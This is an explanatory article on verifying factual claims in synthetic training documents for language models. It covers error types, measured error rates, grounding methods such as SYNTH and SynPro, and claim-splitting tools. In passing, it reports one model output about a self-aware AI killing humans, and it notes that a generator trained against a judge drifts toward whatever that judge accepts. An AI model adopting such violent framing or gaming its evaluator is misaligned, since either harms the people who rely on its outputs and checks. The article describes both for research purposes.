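# Verifying factual claims in synthetic long-form training documents

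## What synthetic training documents are and how they go wrong

A synthetic training document is a text that one language model writes and developers use to train another. It may look like a textbook chapter, a news report, an encyclopedia entry or a list of questions and answers. A collection can hold more than a billion of these documents, far too many for anyone to read, so a false statement goes into training unless an automatic check catches it.

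A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each position in each training document, the training program looks at the token that actually comes next and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that fix its behavior) so that this token becomes more probable. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, write the goal as

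$$\arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{d \in \mathcal{D}} \log p_{\theta}(d)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection, $d$ is a document, $\theta$ is the parameters, and $p_{\theta}(d)$ is the probability of the whole document, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. The formula has no term for truth, so training makes false sentences more probable in the same way as true ones. Pretraining is the first long round of this training. Continued pretraining trains an existing model further, with the same objective, on new raw text.

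Developers usually generate training text because human-written text is running short. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) estimates that, for the next generation of the largest models, the available text is around 10% of the amount that would make the best use of the computing budget. Developers can train on the same text again, but the returns shrink after a few passes.

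Developers can also choose the qualities they want in generated text. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, looked through samples of public code and found many snippets that depended on missing files or only set constants. They conjectured that a model would learn better from text that had the qualities of a good textbook, and had a model write some. Models pick up tone as well as content from their training text. When Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, asked models to continue a sentence about an AI that had just become self-aware, a model trained on web text wrote about killing humans. Their own model, trained almost entirely on synthetic text, wrote about trying to understand the motives behind its instructions. This is an illustration from a single prompt, chosen by the people who built the model, and not a measurement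 of the effect.

Synthetic text helps mostly when developers mix it with real text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than a thousand models and compared how well they predicted unseen text. At larger data budgets, models trained on one third rephrased web pages and two thirds ordinary ones reached the same performance 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Training on rephrased pages alone gave no speedup, and training on synthetic textbooks alone gave notably worse results than training on web text.

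### Three ways of making a document

In rephrasing, the generator (the model that writes the text) rewrites an existing page as instructed, for example as clean encyclopedic prose or as questions and answers. All the facts should come from the page. Kang and colleagues made their rephrased text from a public archive of web pages.

A generator can also use a reference text to write a new essay, dialogue or set of exercises on the same subject. SYNTH, the corpus in *It's All Training* (2026), starts from about 50,000 Wikipedia articles in this way. The new form usually needs connecting material, such as causes, examples and explanations, and the generator may add some that the source doesn't support.

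When a generator writes from memory, it gets a topic and perhaps an intended audience but no source text, so every fact comes from what its parameters retained from training. Kang and colleagues made synthetic textbooks this way, using a 7-billion-parameter model to write chapters on topics set by keywords from web pages. They also note that the developers of Phi-4, a later model in the textbook line, acknowledged limited factual grounding and a higher risk of hallucination, or fluent invention. DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, says writing from memory also costs more because it requires a large generator, while small ones can rephrase existing text.

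The borders between these categories are loose. Yang and colleagues pair up similar documents from a web collection, train a model to produce one member of a pair when given the other, and then run it over the whole collection. Each output therefore starts from a real page. But when given a Wikipedia article on the film *The Karate Kid*, the model produced a page of trivia, including an anecdote about an actress telephoning the director to demand her part. The output shared little with the article beyond its topic. A checker who uses the article as the source passage, the trusted text that the new one is tested against, won't find most of the trivia there.

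### From textbooks to web-scale corpora

The synthetic textbooks used to train Phi-1, which Gunasekar and colleagues released in June 2023, contained less than 1 billion tokens of Python instruction, all generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Three months later, Li and colleagues added roughly 20 billion synthetic tokens of general knowledge and common sense for Phi-1.5, starting from 20,000 chosen topics. The only human-written part of that model's training data was 6 billion tokens of filtered code. Cosmopedia, an open imitation of the Phi-1.5 data from 2024, contained 25 billion tokens in over 30 million samples, including textbooks, blog posts, stories and how-to articles, according to IndiaAI's *Cosmopedia redefining the synthetic data landscape with the largest open dataset*.

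Rephrasing then became the dominant method at the largest scale. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) report two trillion rephrased tokens in the Nemotron-CC corpus and 400 billion in REWIRE. Their own corpus, FinePhrase, contains 486 billion tokens in 1.35 billion samples, each a web page rewritten as a math problem, an FAQ, a table or a tutorial. Other corpora mix synthetic text with other data. For example, the 10.6 trillion training tokens described in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) include machine-written code reviews and programming explanations.

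A developer who chooses a generator by the benchmark scores of models trained on its text can end up with the less accurate generator, so accuracy needs a separate check. Niklaus and colleagues chose SmolLM2, a small model, to generate FinePhrase because models trained on its text scored best. In an audit of 10,000 of its math rewrites, only 57.3% of the equations were arithmetically correct. A rival generator, Qwen 3, got 78.9% right, but models trained on its text scored lower. The researchers attribute SmolLM2's higher scores to the variety of its output.

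### True, faithful and supported

A claim is true if the world is as the claim describes it. A text is faithful if it states only what its source passage supports. A claim is supported if the checker's available evidence backs it, contradicted if that evidence conflicts with it, and unverifiable if the evidence is not enough to decide.

If a web page gives the wrong height for a mountain, a rewrite that copies the figure is faithful to the page but false. The rewrite can also contain a true statement that is unfaithful, for example if the generator correctly adds which country the mountain is in when the page never mentions it.

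Whether a claim is supported depends on which evidence the checker uses. In one sample that Niklaus and colleagues print, the generator turned a page about the architect Paul Revere Williams into a table of celebrity clients, followed by a question and answer. The answer names Danny Thomas, who is not in the table. A checker with only the table could not verify that Thomas was a client, but the original page probably supports the claim, since another rewrite of that page also lists him.

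Evidence can also support a false claim, because the evidence itself may be wrong or out of date. For example, a 2019 newspaper article might support a claim about who runs a company, but someone else may run it now.

### Kinds of error

A synthetic news digest might contain a sentence like this invented one: "The agency fined Arden Bank $12 million in March 2024, its largest penalty to date, after ignoring warnings for years." It looks ordinary but could be wrong in at least six ways.

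| Kind of error | How it could affect the Arden Bank sentence |
|---|---|
| Invented fact | The agency never fined the bank. |
| Altered detail | The fine was $1.2 million, or came in May. |
| Outdated fact | The agency has since imposed a larger penalty, so "largest to date" no longer holds. |
| Wrong attribution | A different regulator imposed the fine. |
| Invented citation | The generator adds "according to the agency's 2024 enforcement review", and no such review exists. |
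| Slanted account of true facts | Every figure is right, but the text leaves out that the bank had already repaid its customers. |

Invented facts and altered details need different checks. *PrefixNLI* (2025), which is about catching inconsistencies while a model is still writing, uses separate instructions to produce each: one asks for a plausible inference that the document never stated, the other for a misstated minor detail such as a date or a count. An invented fact has no counterpart in the source, but an altered detail has a near match there, so a loose comparison will miss it. In one rewrite from the Williams samples, the architect becomes the American Institute of Architects' "first black fellow" in 1957. In another, he enters its "first Black Fellowship", which changes a personal honor into an institution.

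One short text can contain several kinds of error. Yang and colleagues print a synthetic article about glue that attributes the Swan Ecolabel, a Nordic environmental mark, to the Swedish Environment Agency. This is a wrong attribution, since their correction names the Nordic Council of Ministers. The article also states that adhesives must have 50% renewable content, while the correction gives 20%.

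Slant is harder to trace to a single statement. Another of their seed documents is a forum post about San Diego coffeehouses, which says that Café Lestat buys good beans but has average baristas who can't make excellent espresso. In one synthetic version, Lestat is "by far" a stand-out and the baristas are amazing. This rewrite reverses an opinion, but a subtler one could drop the complaints and turn a mixed review into an advertisement in which every sentence is accurate.

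### How many documents contain errors

Yang and colleagues measured the problem in two synthetic collections they built, one starting from 10 billion tokens of real text and the other from 50 billion. They drew 10,000 documents from each, plus 10,000 real ones, and had a language model classify each document's factuality. The model marked factuality as undefined if the text was mainly opinion or concerned private or unknown people and things.

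| Source of documents | Factuality undefined | No factual error | Factual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 31.44% | 66.74% | 1.81% |
| Synthetic, smaller run | 34.43% | 50.47% | 15.09% |
| Synthetic, larger run | 31.91% | 59.43% | 8.65% |

Since about a third of every sample drops out as undefined, the rates among checkable documents are higher: 2.6% for real text, 23% for the smaller run and 12.7% for the larger. These rates describe whole documents, and a document with one wrong date counts the same as one with twenty inventions. If a text makes thirty claims and each has an independent 1% chance of being false, about 26% of such texts will contain at least one error. So the 23% figure is compatible with claims that are individually about 99% correct. (Real errors probably cluster, which would change the sum.)

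The judge's instructions included the document and some definitions but no source passage or outside evidence, so it could only compare the text with knowledge stored in its own parameters. That may be enough to check a famous footballer's career, but it cannot establish that an obscure claim is true. An invented person may look like a private one, so a document about them may end up in the undefined third. Slanted opinion pieces like the coffeehouse review would tend to end up there too.

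The list of errors detected in the glue article includes a false alarm and misses a real inconsistency. The article places UHU's owner, Bolton Adhesives, in the Netherlands. The list includes this as an error because UHU is based in Germany, but both statements can be true. The article also gives the ecolabel to a brand called Swanee Glue in its headline and to UHU at the end, and the list omits this inconsistency.

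The comparison between the rows is more reliable than any single figure, because the same judge sorted all three samples with the same instructions. The judge would need a strong bias against machine-written prose to produce an eightfold gap between real text and the smaller run. The drop from 15.09% to 8.65% also fits the researchers' explanation that a generator trained on more real text learns more facts. The percentages are rough estimates of how many documents are actually false.

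### The checks in order

A more careful procedure, described in full below, checks claims one at a time and gives the checker something to compare each one with.

1. Choose a source passage, where there is one, and generate the document from it.
2. Split the document into atomic claims, each a short statement with one checkable piece of information. Rewrite each so that it makes sense alone, a step known as decontextualization. In the Arden Bank sentence, "the agency" needs a name before anyone can look it up.
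3. Find evidence for each claim, in the source passage or elsewhere.
4. Test the citations: whether each cited work exists, and whether it backs the sentence that cites it.
5. Give each claim and its evidence to a verifier, a model or program that returns one of the three verdicts: supported, contradicted or unverifiable.
6. Decide what to do with the failures. The developer can repair the claim, delete it or reject the whole document.

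*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes a working version with fewer steps: choosing human-written or generated documents, filtering out the incorrect claims, and merging the rest into a new training text.

A verifier's miss rate is the share of false or unsupported claims that it passes, and its false-flag rate is the share of true and supported claims that it rejects. Neither rate covers mistakes made in earlier steps. For example, if the splitting step drops the phrase about ignored warnings, the verifier can't check it.

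Checking every document can take far more computing time than generating them all. Niklaus and colleagues generated FinePhrase in about 14,700 GPU hours. A check that took one second of processor time per document would need 375,000 hours, about 25 times as much. Checking a sample takes far less. Before each large run, Yang and colleagues generated a small batch and checked it for repetition, copying and irrelevance. Developers can use such a check to fix the generator before the run begins, but errors in unsampled documents stay in the corpus.

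## Generating documents from sources

Developers can prevent many errors by giving the generator a source passage and limiting how it may use that passage. The tightest limits allow almost no new wording. ProX and RefineX, two methods for cleaning web text, let a model delete parts of a page and tidy up the rest. A model that can only delete can't invent a date, though it can still cut a sentence the reader needed. Rephrasing a page gives the model more freedom, and turning the page into questions or a tutorial gives it even more.

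Instructions alone do little to keep a small generator close to its source. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* tested an off-the-shelf model with about 1 billion parameters on web pages. The model was asked to write questions about facts in each page, with correct answers, but its answers were unfaithful 57.0% of the time, according to a judge model. A larger generator would probably do better, but developers have a reason to use a small one. When Niklaus and colleagues used generators with more than about 1 billion parameters, the models trained on the output mostly scored little or no higher on benchmarks.

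### SYNTH: questions that fit a passage

SYNTH, which the company PleIAs and its academic partners described in September 2026, limits the generator through the design of the task. It turns about 80 million tokens of source text into almost 80 billion tokens of synthetic text.

1. Choose the seeds, meaning the source passages. Most come from Wikipedia's "vital articles", about 50,000 that its editors consider the most important. The developers added 8,698 articles on law, medicine and chemistry, which makes 58,698. They used every section of the top 10,000 vital articles, but only the introductions of the rest.
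2. Write a question. A 12-billion-parameter model reads one seed passage and gets a randomly drawn set of constraints: the type of question, its difficulty, the kind of user asking, the language, the kind of result and, in later batches, the style.
3. Find a neighbor. A search program looks through the seed collection for the paragraph most similar to the seed passage.
4. Write the answer. Another model gets the question, the seed passage and the neighbor. It writes a reasoning trace (the steps leading to an answer) and then the answer itself. Symbols in the trace mark how certain each step is.

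The developers used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model from Google, to write the training examples for the two smaller models. This took about 7,300 calls for writing questions and 6,000 for answering.

Because the question comes from the passage, the passage normally contains the answer, so the answering model doesn't have to recall the fact as it would when writing a textbook from memory. It can still misread the passage or add to it.

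Pairing a paragraph with a neighbor makes the answers more varied. *It's All Training* says this creates "semantic bridges" that a single paragraph would not produce. But a sentence that links two articles may state a connection that neither article makes. The generator may also swap details between similar paragraphs, such as the biographies of two kings with the same name.

In 20% of the rows, the question calls for a refusal, a correction or a hedge. Half of these are negative questions, which the sources can't answer, a quarter are absurd, and a quarter are ambiguous. An absurd question might ask which airline Scipio Africanus took to Carthage. If every question in the corpus had a confident answer, a model trained on it would learn to answer everything. When refusing, though, the answering model could write that a fact is unknown when the two paragraphs it was given merely omit it.

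The arithmetic part of SYNTH has a built-in check. The developers took about 3,000 problem templates, changed the numbers at random and had a program recompute each solution. Claims about history and biology can't be checked this way because they have no equivalent calculation to rerun.

For the rest of the corpus, the developers relied on grounding. *It's All Training* describes the training signal as rewarding "verified facts rather than plausible-sounding ones", but the facts are verified only in the sense that the passage is a real Wikipedia text. The reported evaluations of the corpus itself cover writing quality, educational value, signs of reasoning and safety, but none measures how many answers depart from their passages. One classifier rated 100 documents per corpus for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. SYNTH averaged 2.23, and a collection of Wikipedia articles averaged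 1.64. A text derived from Wikipedia can't easily be more accurate than Wikipedia, so SYNTH's higher score must reflect presentation.

The developers checked facts in the answers of models trained on SYNTH, but this test can't distinguish an error in the corpus from a fact the model failed to memorize. They could have estimated the corpus's error rate by comparing a few thousand SYNTH answers with their stored passages.

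### SynPro: rewarding the generator for staying close

SynPro, from May 2026, changes the generator itself through reinforcement learning. The generator writes eight versions of a document, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kind of output more probable. The score is a weighted sum:

$$r = \lambda_{\text{quality}}\, r_{\text{quality}} + \lambda_{\text{faithful}}\, r_{\text{faithful}} + \lambda_{\text{influence}}\, r_{\text{influence}}$$

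The researchers chose weights of 1, 1 and 3 to keep the terms at a similar scale. The quality term is a grade from DataMan, a small model that rates writing. The influence term measures how much better the current model predicts the new text after a brief update on a reference set of tasks, so it favors text that the model can still learn something useful from.

Neither term involves the source, so a generator could raise both by inventing content. When the researchers trained the generator without the faithfulness term, its rephrased pages drifted further from their sources than the untrained generator's pages did.

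For rephrasing, the faithfulness term combines three tests:

$$r_{\text{faithful}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } B \ge 0.65,\ S = 1 \text{ and } L \le 1.25 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $B$ is the BERTScore between the source and the rewrite, $S$ is 1 if the rewrite keeps the source's layout and 0 if it doesn't, and $L$ is the length of the rewrite divided by the length of the source. Failing any one test makes the whole term 0. BERTScore measures similarity of meaning. It represents each token as a list of numbers that depends on its context, matches each token in one text to the closest token in the other, and averages the similarities. The structure test prompts a small language model to ignore meaning and compare only layout, for example whether a bulleted list is still a list. The length test rejects a rewrite more than 25% longer than its source, which limits how much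 a generator can add.

### Why a similarity threshold can pass a false sentence

Suppose the source reads "The agency fined Arden Bank $12 million in March 2024", and the rewrite changes March to May. Nine of the ten words are the same. If each of those scores 1 and the changed month scores 0.8, because the names of months appear in similar contexts, the average is

$$\frac{9 \times 1 + 0.8}{10} = 0.98$$

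Even if the changed word scored 0, the average would be 0.90, far above 0.65. (The real calculation is more complicated because changing one word slightly alters the numbers for its neighbors.) In a page of several hundred words, one wrong month would barely move the average. The layout and length haven't changed either, so the false rewrite receives the full faithfulness reward.

An accurate paraphrase such as "In March 2024 the regulator ordered Arden Bank to pay a $12 million penalty" could score lower because it shares fewer words with the original. A threshold low enough to accept real rephrasing therefore also has to accept small factual changes. The untrained generator's rewrites had an average similarity of 0.68, already above the threshold. Training raised the average to 0.75, while training without the faithfulness term lowered it to 0.52. The test can catch a rewrite that strays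 from its subject, but it is poorly suited to detecting altered details.

One of the printed examples contains such a change. The source, an article about exam nerves, advises readers to picture themselves "missing problems and staying calm". In a rewrite by a trained SynPro generator, they picture themselves "bypassing difficult problems", which changes the advice from tolerating mistakes to skipping questions.

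### A judge for reformatted text

Word-by-word similarity works even less well when a page is turned into questions and answers, so SynPro uses a separate judge for these. The judge is a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 10,000 labels from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a larger model. It compares each question and answer with the source and labels the pair as faithful, as off-topic, or as wrong or unsupported. It reached 95% accuracy on validation data. The validation labels probably also came from Gemini, in which case the figure measures agreement with Gemini, including any mistakes it made.

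The researchers then tested three generators on 1,000 documents that they had kept out of the reinforcement learning.

| Generator | Outputs that the judge labeled faithful |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 34.8% |
| Trained without the faithfulness reward | 55.0% |
| Full SynPro | 96.1% |

After full training, unfaithful answers fell from 57.0% to at most 3.9%, a figure that also includes off-topic questions. However, the judge that measured this drop also supplied the reward, and training pushes a generator toward whatever the judge accepts, including errors it misses. The remaining 3.9% is also smaller than the judge's 5% error rate.

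For an independent check, the researchers extracted the names of people, places and organizations from the outputs and looked for them in the sources. More than 80% of the names matched in 76% of SynPro's outputs and 62% of the untrained generator's. The improvement is much smaller on this check, which also can't detect a false statement that uses names from the source.

One of the printed SynPro examples gets every name right but reverses an opinion in the source. In the source, many people "treasured" the militia system because it deprived the government of an excuse for keeping a standing army. An early SynPro generator, already trained for faithfulness, produced a question about which system people *criticized* for depriving the government of that excuse, with the answer "The militia system". The researchers describe all the outputs in these examples as grounded in the source.

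SynPro uses its judge to train the generator but not to filter what the trained generator writes. All of that output goes into the training set, including any remaining errors. Skipping the filter keeps the computing time fairly low. In the larger of the two runs for which SynPro reports a breakdown, training the generator and generating the text together took 19.2% of the computing time.

### Checking each sample against its own passage

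A developer can instead test every finished sample and reject those that fail. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built this kind of test into CuratorKIT, a software library for preparing the question-and-answer data that developers use after pretraining. When the generator writes an answer, the library stores the exact passage the generator was given. A judge model later receives both and assesses whether the answer is factually accurate, whether the passage supports it, whether the two conflict, and whether the generator relied on its memory instead of the passage.

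The judge returns lists of supported and unsupported claims and a score from 0 to 1. By default, the gate rejects anything below 0.7 and saves the rejected sample with its score and the problems the judge found. The developers recommend using a separate, stronger model as judge, because models tend to score their own text leniently. The 0.7 cut-off allows some unsupported content, so a long answer with nine sound details and one invented one might well pass.

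Storing the passage means a checker doesn't have to search for the source again and risk finding a similar passage that lacks the relevant fact or gives a different figure. In practice, the benefit looks modest. In *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation*, Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran the gate with a stricter cut-off of 0.8 on 3,507 labeled responses from FaithDial, a dialogue benchmark. With the largest judge and the exact passage, 64.2% of faithful responses passed, and 58.8% of the responses that passed were faithful. With a retrieved passage, the figures were 61.5% and 56.6%. With the smallest judge, retrieval scored slightly higher on a measure that combines the two.

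Even in the best of these settings, about 41% of the responses that passed were unfaithful. That share depends on how many responses were unfaithful to begin with, and conversation differs from textbook prose, so the figure doesn't apply directly to synthetic documents.

The team also planted errors in about a fifth of the samples that its generators wrote from contracts, medical abstracts and Wikipedia. The system, which also ran a second gate for general quality, caught 82% to 90% of planted contradictions from the two larger generators, but only 20% to 30% from the smallest. The rate for the smallest may be low because it often failed to write the error it was told to write, which would leave nothing to catch. Answers that drew on the generator's memory were harder to catch than contradictions, and the system stopped 48% to 78% of those from the two larger generators.

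The quality gate could not have done this alone, because it scores helpfulness and similar traits without access to the source. On FaithDial, it passed only 14% to 45% of the faithful responses, depending on the judge. This is also a reason not to treat SYNTH's high quality ratings as evidence of accuracy.

When there is no source passage, a developer can construct a substitute. Evidence Rewrite, a method from *Stick to What You Know* (2026), has a model answer from memory, splits the answer into claims, and checks each claim against outside evidence. A rewriter then composes a new answer from the supported claims. An earlier method, FLAME, treated everything the model wrote as known, even when it was false. The rewriter in Evidence Rewrite can still alter a claim while combining it with others, so its text also needs a faithfulness check.

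### Methods with no reported check

*It's All Training* criticizes two other ways of expanding a source. EntiGraph generates text about relations between the entities in a document, and the criticism is that it can introduce claims the document doesn't contain. For example, if an article mentions two banks without connecting them, a generator that has to describe their relationship may invent one. In Active Reading, a model devises its own strategies for studying a document and writes out the results, and the criticism is that no explicit step verifies the facts. Developers have used Active Reading to generate a trillion tokens of study material from Wikipedia, which would contain a billion false claims if there were one per thousand tokens.

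The criticism comes from the developers of a competing method and includes no error rate for either method. It also partly applies to SYNTH, which starts from real passages like the other two and has no reported step for checking its written answers. SYNTH's advantage is that most of its questions can be answered from the passage, so the generator has less need to invent anything.

Companies' technical reports can say little about whether synthetic documents are checked against their sources. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on about 8.2 trillion tokens, including synthetic text. The data pipeline removes duplicates, filters for quality, adjusts the mix of subjects and scores difficulty. As summarized in the report, none of these steps compares a synthetic document with its source. The report refers readers to an earlier one for details, so the developers may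 run such a check without mentioning it here.

Some prompts also require the generator to invent material. Niklaus and colleagues compared rewriting prompts by the benchmark scores of models trained on the output. One prompt, "Continue", has the generator extend a page in the same style, which means adding material the page doesn't contain. Their best-scoring prompt turns a page into a mathematical word problem, which often needs made-up quantities. Inventing a number of apples for an exercise is harmless, but inventing a budget for a real city might not be, because the model is trained on the same kind of sentence in both cases.

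### Errors, gaps and age

Grounding a document in a source can make it only as reliable as that source. SYNTH expands every seed passage a hundredfold, so a wrong date in one Wikipedia paragraph could turn up in dozens of questions and answers. Models learn facts well from this kind of text because it repeats them in different wording, so they would learn the wrong date equally well.

A strict faithfulness check can preserve such errors. SynPro's judge requires that the source support an answer and not contradict it. If a web page gives the wrong year for a treaty and the generator writes the right one, the answer fails the check. Developers who want generators to correct errors in their sources have to allow some departures from the text, and need another way to tell corrections from fabrications.

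Generated documents also inherit gaps in their source material. For about 40,000 of its articles, SYNTH uses only the introduction, so the generator's input omits any dispute covered only later in the article. The developers acknowledge that the seeds reflect the interests of contributors to the English-language Wikipedia. About 20% of the corpus is in other languages, but that portion also comes from seeds chosen with English in mind. Models trained on SYNTH also contain little knowledge beyond the seed articles.

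Sources also go out of date. SYNTH adds 130 documents, some about events and AI research more recent than its copy of Wikipedia, but that is too few to update 58,698 articles. Rewriting can make the problem worse by removing the date. SynPro prompts its generator to delete website headers and generic footers, which is sensible for menus and privacy notices, but on many news pages the header also contains the publication date. Without it, a reader can't tell which year "the company's current chief executive" refers to.

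A generator can repair a source when the fault is visible in the text. In one of SynPro's examples, web scraping had left the name of a chemical, 2,3-butanediol, in the middle of a sentence about embryo formation. Rephrasing removes stray text like this. But finding a plausible but wrong year takes evidence from outside the passage.

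## Splitting a document into checkable claims

A single true-or-false verdict on a long document is of little use. If a 3,000-word article on bank regulation gets one date wrong, marking the article false would discard hundreds of sound statements, while marking it true would let the wrong date into the training data. Even a sentence can contain too many claims for one verdict. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) found that sentences in ChatGPT's biographies of real people contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

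Most checkers therefore judge claims one at a time. Getting from a document to a list of claims takes up to four operations, though some methods skip one or change the order:

1. Select the sentences that state something checkable, and leave out opinions, advice and questions.
2. Split each sentence into atomic claims.
3. Decontextualize the claims, for example by replacing "she" with a name.
4. Remove claims that repeat each other.

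A language model usually does most of this, one sentence at a time, and its mistakes carry over into every later check.

### FActScore and factual precision

Much of the later work builds on FActScore. Min and colleagues had three commercial systems write biographies of 183 people. A model split each biography into atomic facts, freelancers corrected the split, and other freelancers checked every fact against Wikipedia. The score of a text is its factual precision:

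$$P = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of atomic facts in the text, and $s_i$ is 1 if Wikipedia, the chosen source of knowledge, supports fact $i$ and 0 otherwise. A system's score is the average over all the biographies it agreed to write. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%.

The formula counts unverifiable claims as failures. For example, one biography listed *Cleopatra* among an actress's films. Her Wikipedia page didn't mention the film, and the film's page didn't mention her, so the claim counted as unsupported, just as a wrong date would.

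Min and colleagues say the score assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come fairly close to meeting these assumptions, but a synthetic essay on economic policy could violate all three. In any kind of document, the score gives a wrong middle name the same weight as a false accusation of fraud.

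All three systems also made more errors toward the end of a biography than at the start. A developer who checks only the opening paragraphs of synthetic documents will probably underestimate their error rate.

### Selecting what to check

FActScore's splitter turns everything in a text into facts, which suits biographies better than text full of advice and opinion. SAFE, a 2024 system that searches the web for evidence, added instructions to FActScore's splitting prompt and used a separate prompt to restore context, but it still had no instructions for sentences without factual claims.

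Song, Kim and Iyyer objected in *VERISCORE* (2024) that both methods assume every claim can be checked, so their method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims. *VeriFastScore* (2025), which describes a faster version, defines a verifiable claim as one event or state, with the details that identify it, such as time and place. The score excludes opinions, but a verifiable claim still lowers it if the search finds no support.

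VeriScore also penalizes texts that say very little. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs it with GPT-5, gives the final score as

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where $P$ is factual precision and $R$ is a measure of recall, which compares the number of supported claims with the number expected for that kind of text. The expected number is the median across all the models tested. A text with two safe facts can have perfect precision and still get a low $F_1$.

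*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduced Claimify, which extracts claims in stages. It first removes the uncheckable parts of a sentence. It then checks for ambiguity, as in "They will update the policy next year", where "they", "the policy" and "next year" could each mean several things. If readers of the surrounding text would probably agree on one meaning, Claimify rewrites the sentence to make that meaning explicit and splits it into claims. Otherwise it drops the sentence, including any parts that were clear.

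Metropolitansky and Larson compared four methods on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. One of them, DnD, splits sentences and restores context in a single prompt. GPT-4o ran all four methods and judged the results.

| Method | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable details captured | Uncheckable details left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
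| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

The middle column matters most for screening training data. VeriScore's claims are almost all faithful to the text, but they leave out 44% of the checkable details, so any errors there would go unchecked. SAFE and DnD pass most opinions on to the verifier, which wastes computing time and may cause false flags but leaves fewer errors unchecked. Claimify has the best balance, though its inventors also designed the test. When they reviewed 80 sentences by hand, they agreed with 97% of GPT-4o's judgments about which details the claims covered.

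### The Arden Bank sentence as claims

The invented sentence from earlier reads: "The agency fined Arden Bank $12 million in March 2024, its largest penalty to date, after ignoring warnings for years." Suppose the document's first paragraph names the agency as the Norland Financial Authority, which is also invented. A splitter might produce these claims:

1. The Norland Financial Authority fined Arden Bank.
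2. The Norland Financial Authority's fine against Arden Bank was $12 million.
3. The Norland Financial Authority fined Arden Bank in March 2024.
4. The fine against Arden Bank was the Norland Financial Authority's largest penalty up to March 2024.
5. Arden Bank ignored warnings for years before the fine.

One press release could settle claims 1 to 3, but claim 4 needs either a full list of the authority's earlier penalties or a reliable source that has already made the comparison. A single larger fine from 2019 would refute it, but a search for "Arden Bank fine" wouldn't find that fine. The splitter also had to resolve two ambiguities. "Its" could refer to the bank, which may have paid smaller fines before, and "to date" could mean the day the article appeared.

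Claim 5 rests on a guess about who ignored the warnings. Grammatically, the subject of "ignoring" is the agency, which would mean that it ignored warnings for years before finally acting. Most readers would probably assume that the bank ignored them. Both readings are plausible. If the context didn't show which was correct, Claimify would drop the sentence, and then nobody would check the $12 million either. A developer who uses Claimify on training data should treat a dropped sentence as unchecked, since it remains in the document.

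The original sentence also suggests that the bank was fined for ignoring the warnings, but none of the five claims includes this. If the bank ignored warnings about its cybersecurity but the authority fined it for filing its accounts late, all five claims could be true and the sentence would still be misleading.

Even the authority's name may be missing from the splitter's input. VeriScore's splitter receives three sentences before the current one and one after it. If a long article names the agency only at the start, a splitter with so little context would either leave "the agency" in the claim or guess the name. SAFE uses the whole text when it restores context, and Claimify can include section headings.

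### Mistakes in the split

Current models split simple text into claims accurately. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash split 15 responses into 410 claims, which two of the researchers checked by hand. They judged 409 claims (99.8%) faithful to the response. Thirteen claims (3.2%) were accurate but couldn't be understood alone, for instance because of an unexplained pronoun. Gemini missed three claims, for a recall of about 99.3%.

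Those responses were biographies and short factual texts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains, which are among the easiest kinds of prose to split. Claimify's 87.6% on a similar measure comes from more varied answers and a stricter method that counts each detail in a sentence separately. Synthetic essays and dialogues are probably closer to the Copilot answers.

A faithfulness figure also doesn't show which claims are unfaithful, and some unfaithful claims do much more harm than others. In *DecMetrics*, Huang (2025) describes a text that gets the actor Lanny Flaherty's birth date wrong. If the model that splits the text has learned the right date, it may write "Lanny Flaherty was born on December 18, 1949". The verifier then correctly marks this claim as supported, and the wrong date stays in the document. Huang gives this as an illustration and doesn't measure how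 often it happens. It is most likely with well-known facts, because the splitter can only correct an error if it has learned the right answer.

Huang's remedy is to compare the claims with the original text before anyone looks for evidence. A small trained model estimates whether each claim follows from the text, whether the claims together cover the text, and whether any of them overlap. It was 99.1% accurate on test data that Huang generated the same way as its training data, but only 72% accurate on MultiNLI, a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another. The model may therefore be less accurate on other kinds of document.

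Simple rules can catch some of these mistakes without another model's judgment. CREDENCE, a system by Tran, Mai and Le (2026), uses pattern matching and a program that recognizes names to check that every date, amount, person and place in a sentence appears in at least one of its claims. This should catch the silent correction of a birth date, because the document's wrong date would be missing from the claims. It would be less likely to catch a splitter dropping "after ignoring warnings for years", because that phrase contains no name or number.

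CREDENCE also uses a grammar parser to find compound claims, which still combine several statements, and splits them by rule. In the paper's own tests, this removed 47% to 100% of compound claims. Asking the language model to repair its own list is less reliable, because the model can introduce new compound claims while fixing old ones. Tran and colleagues allow only one repair attempt per sentence.

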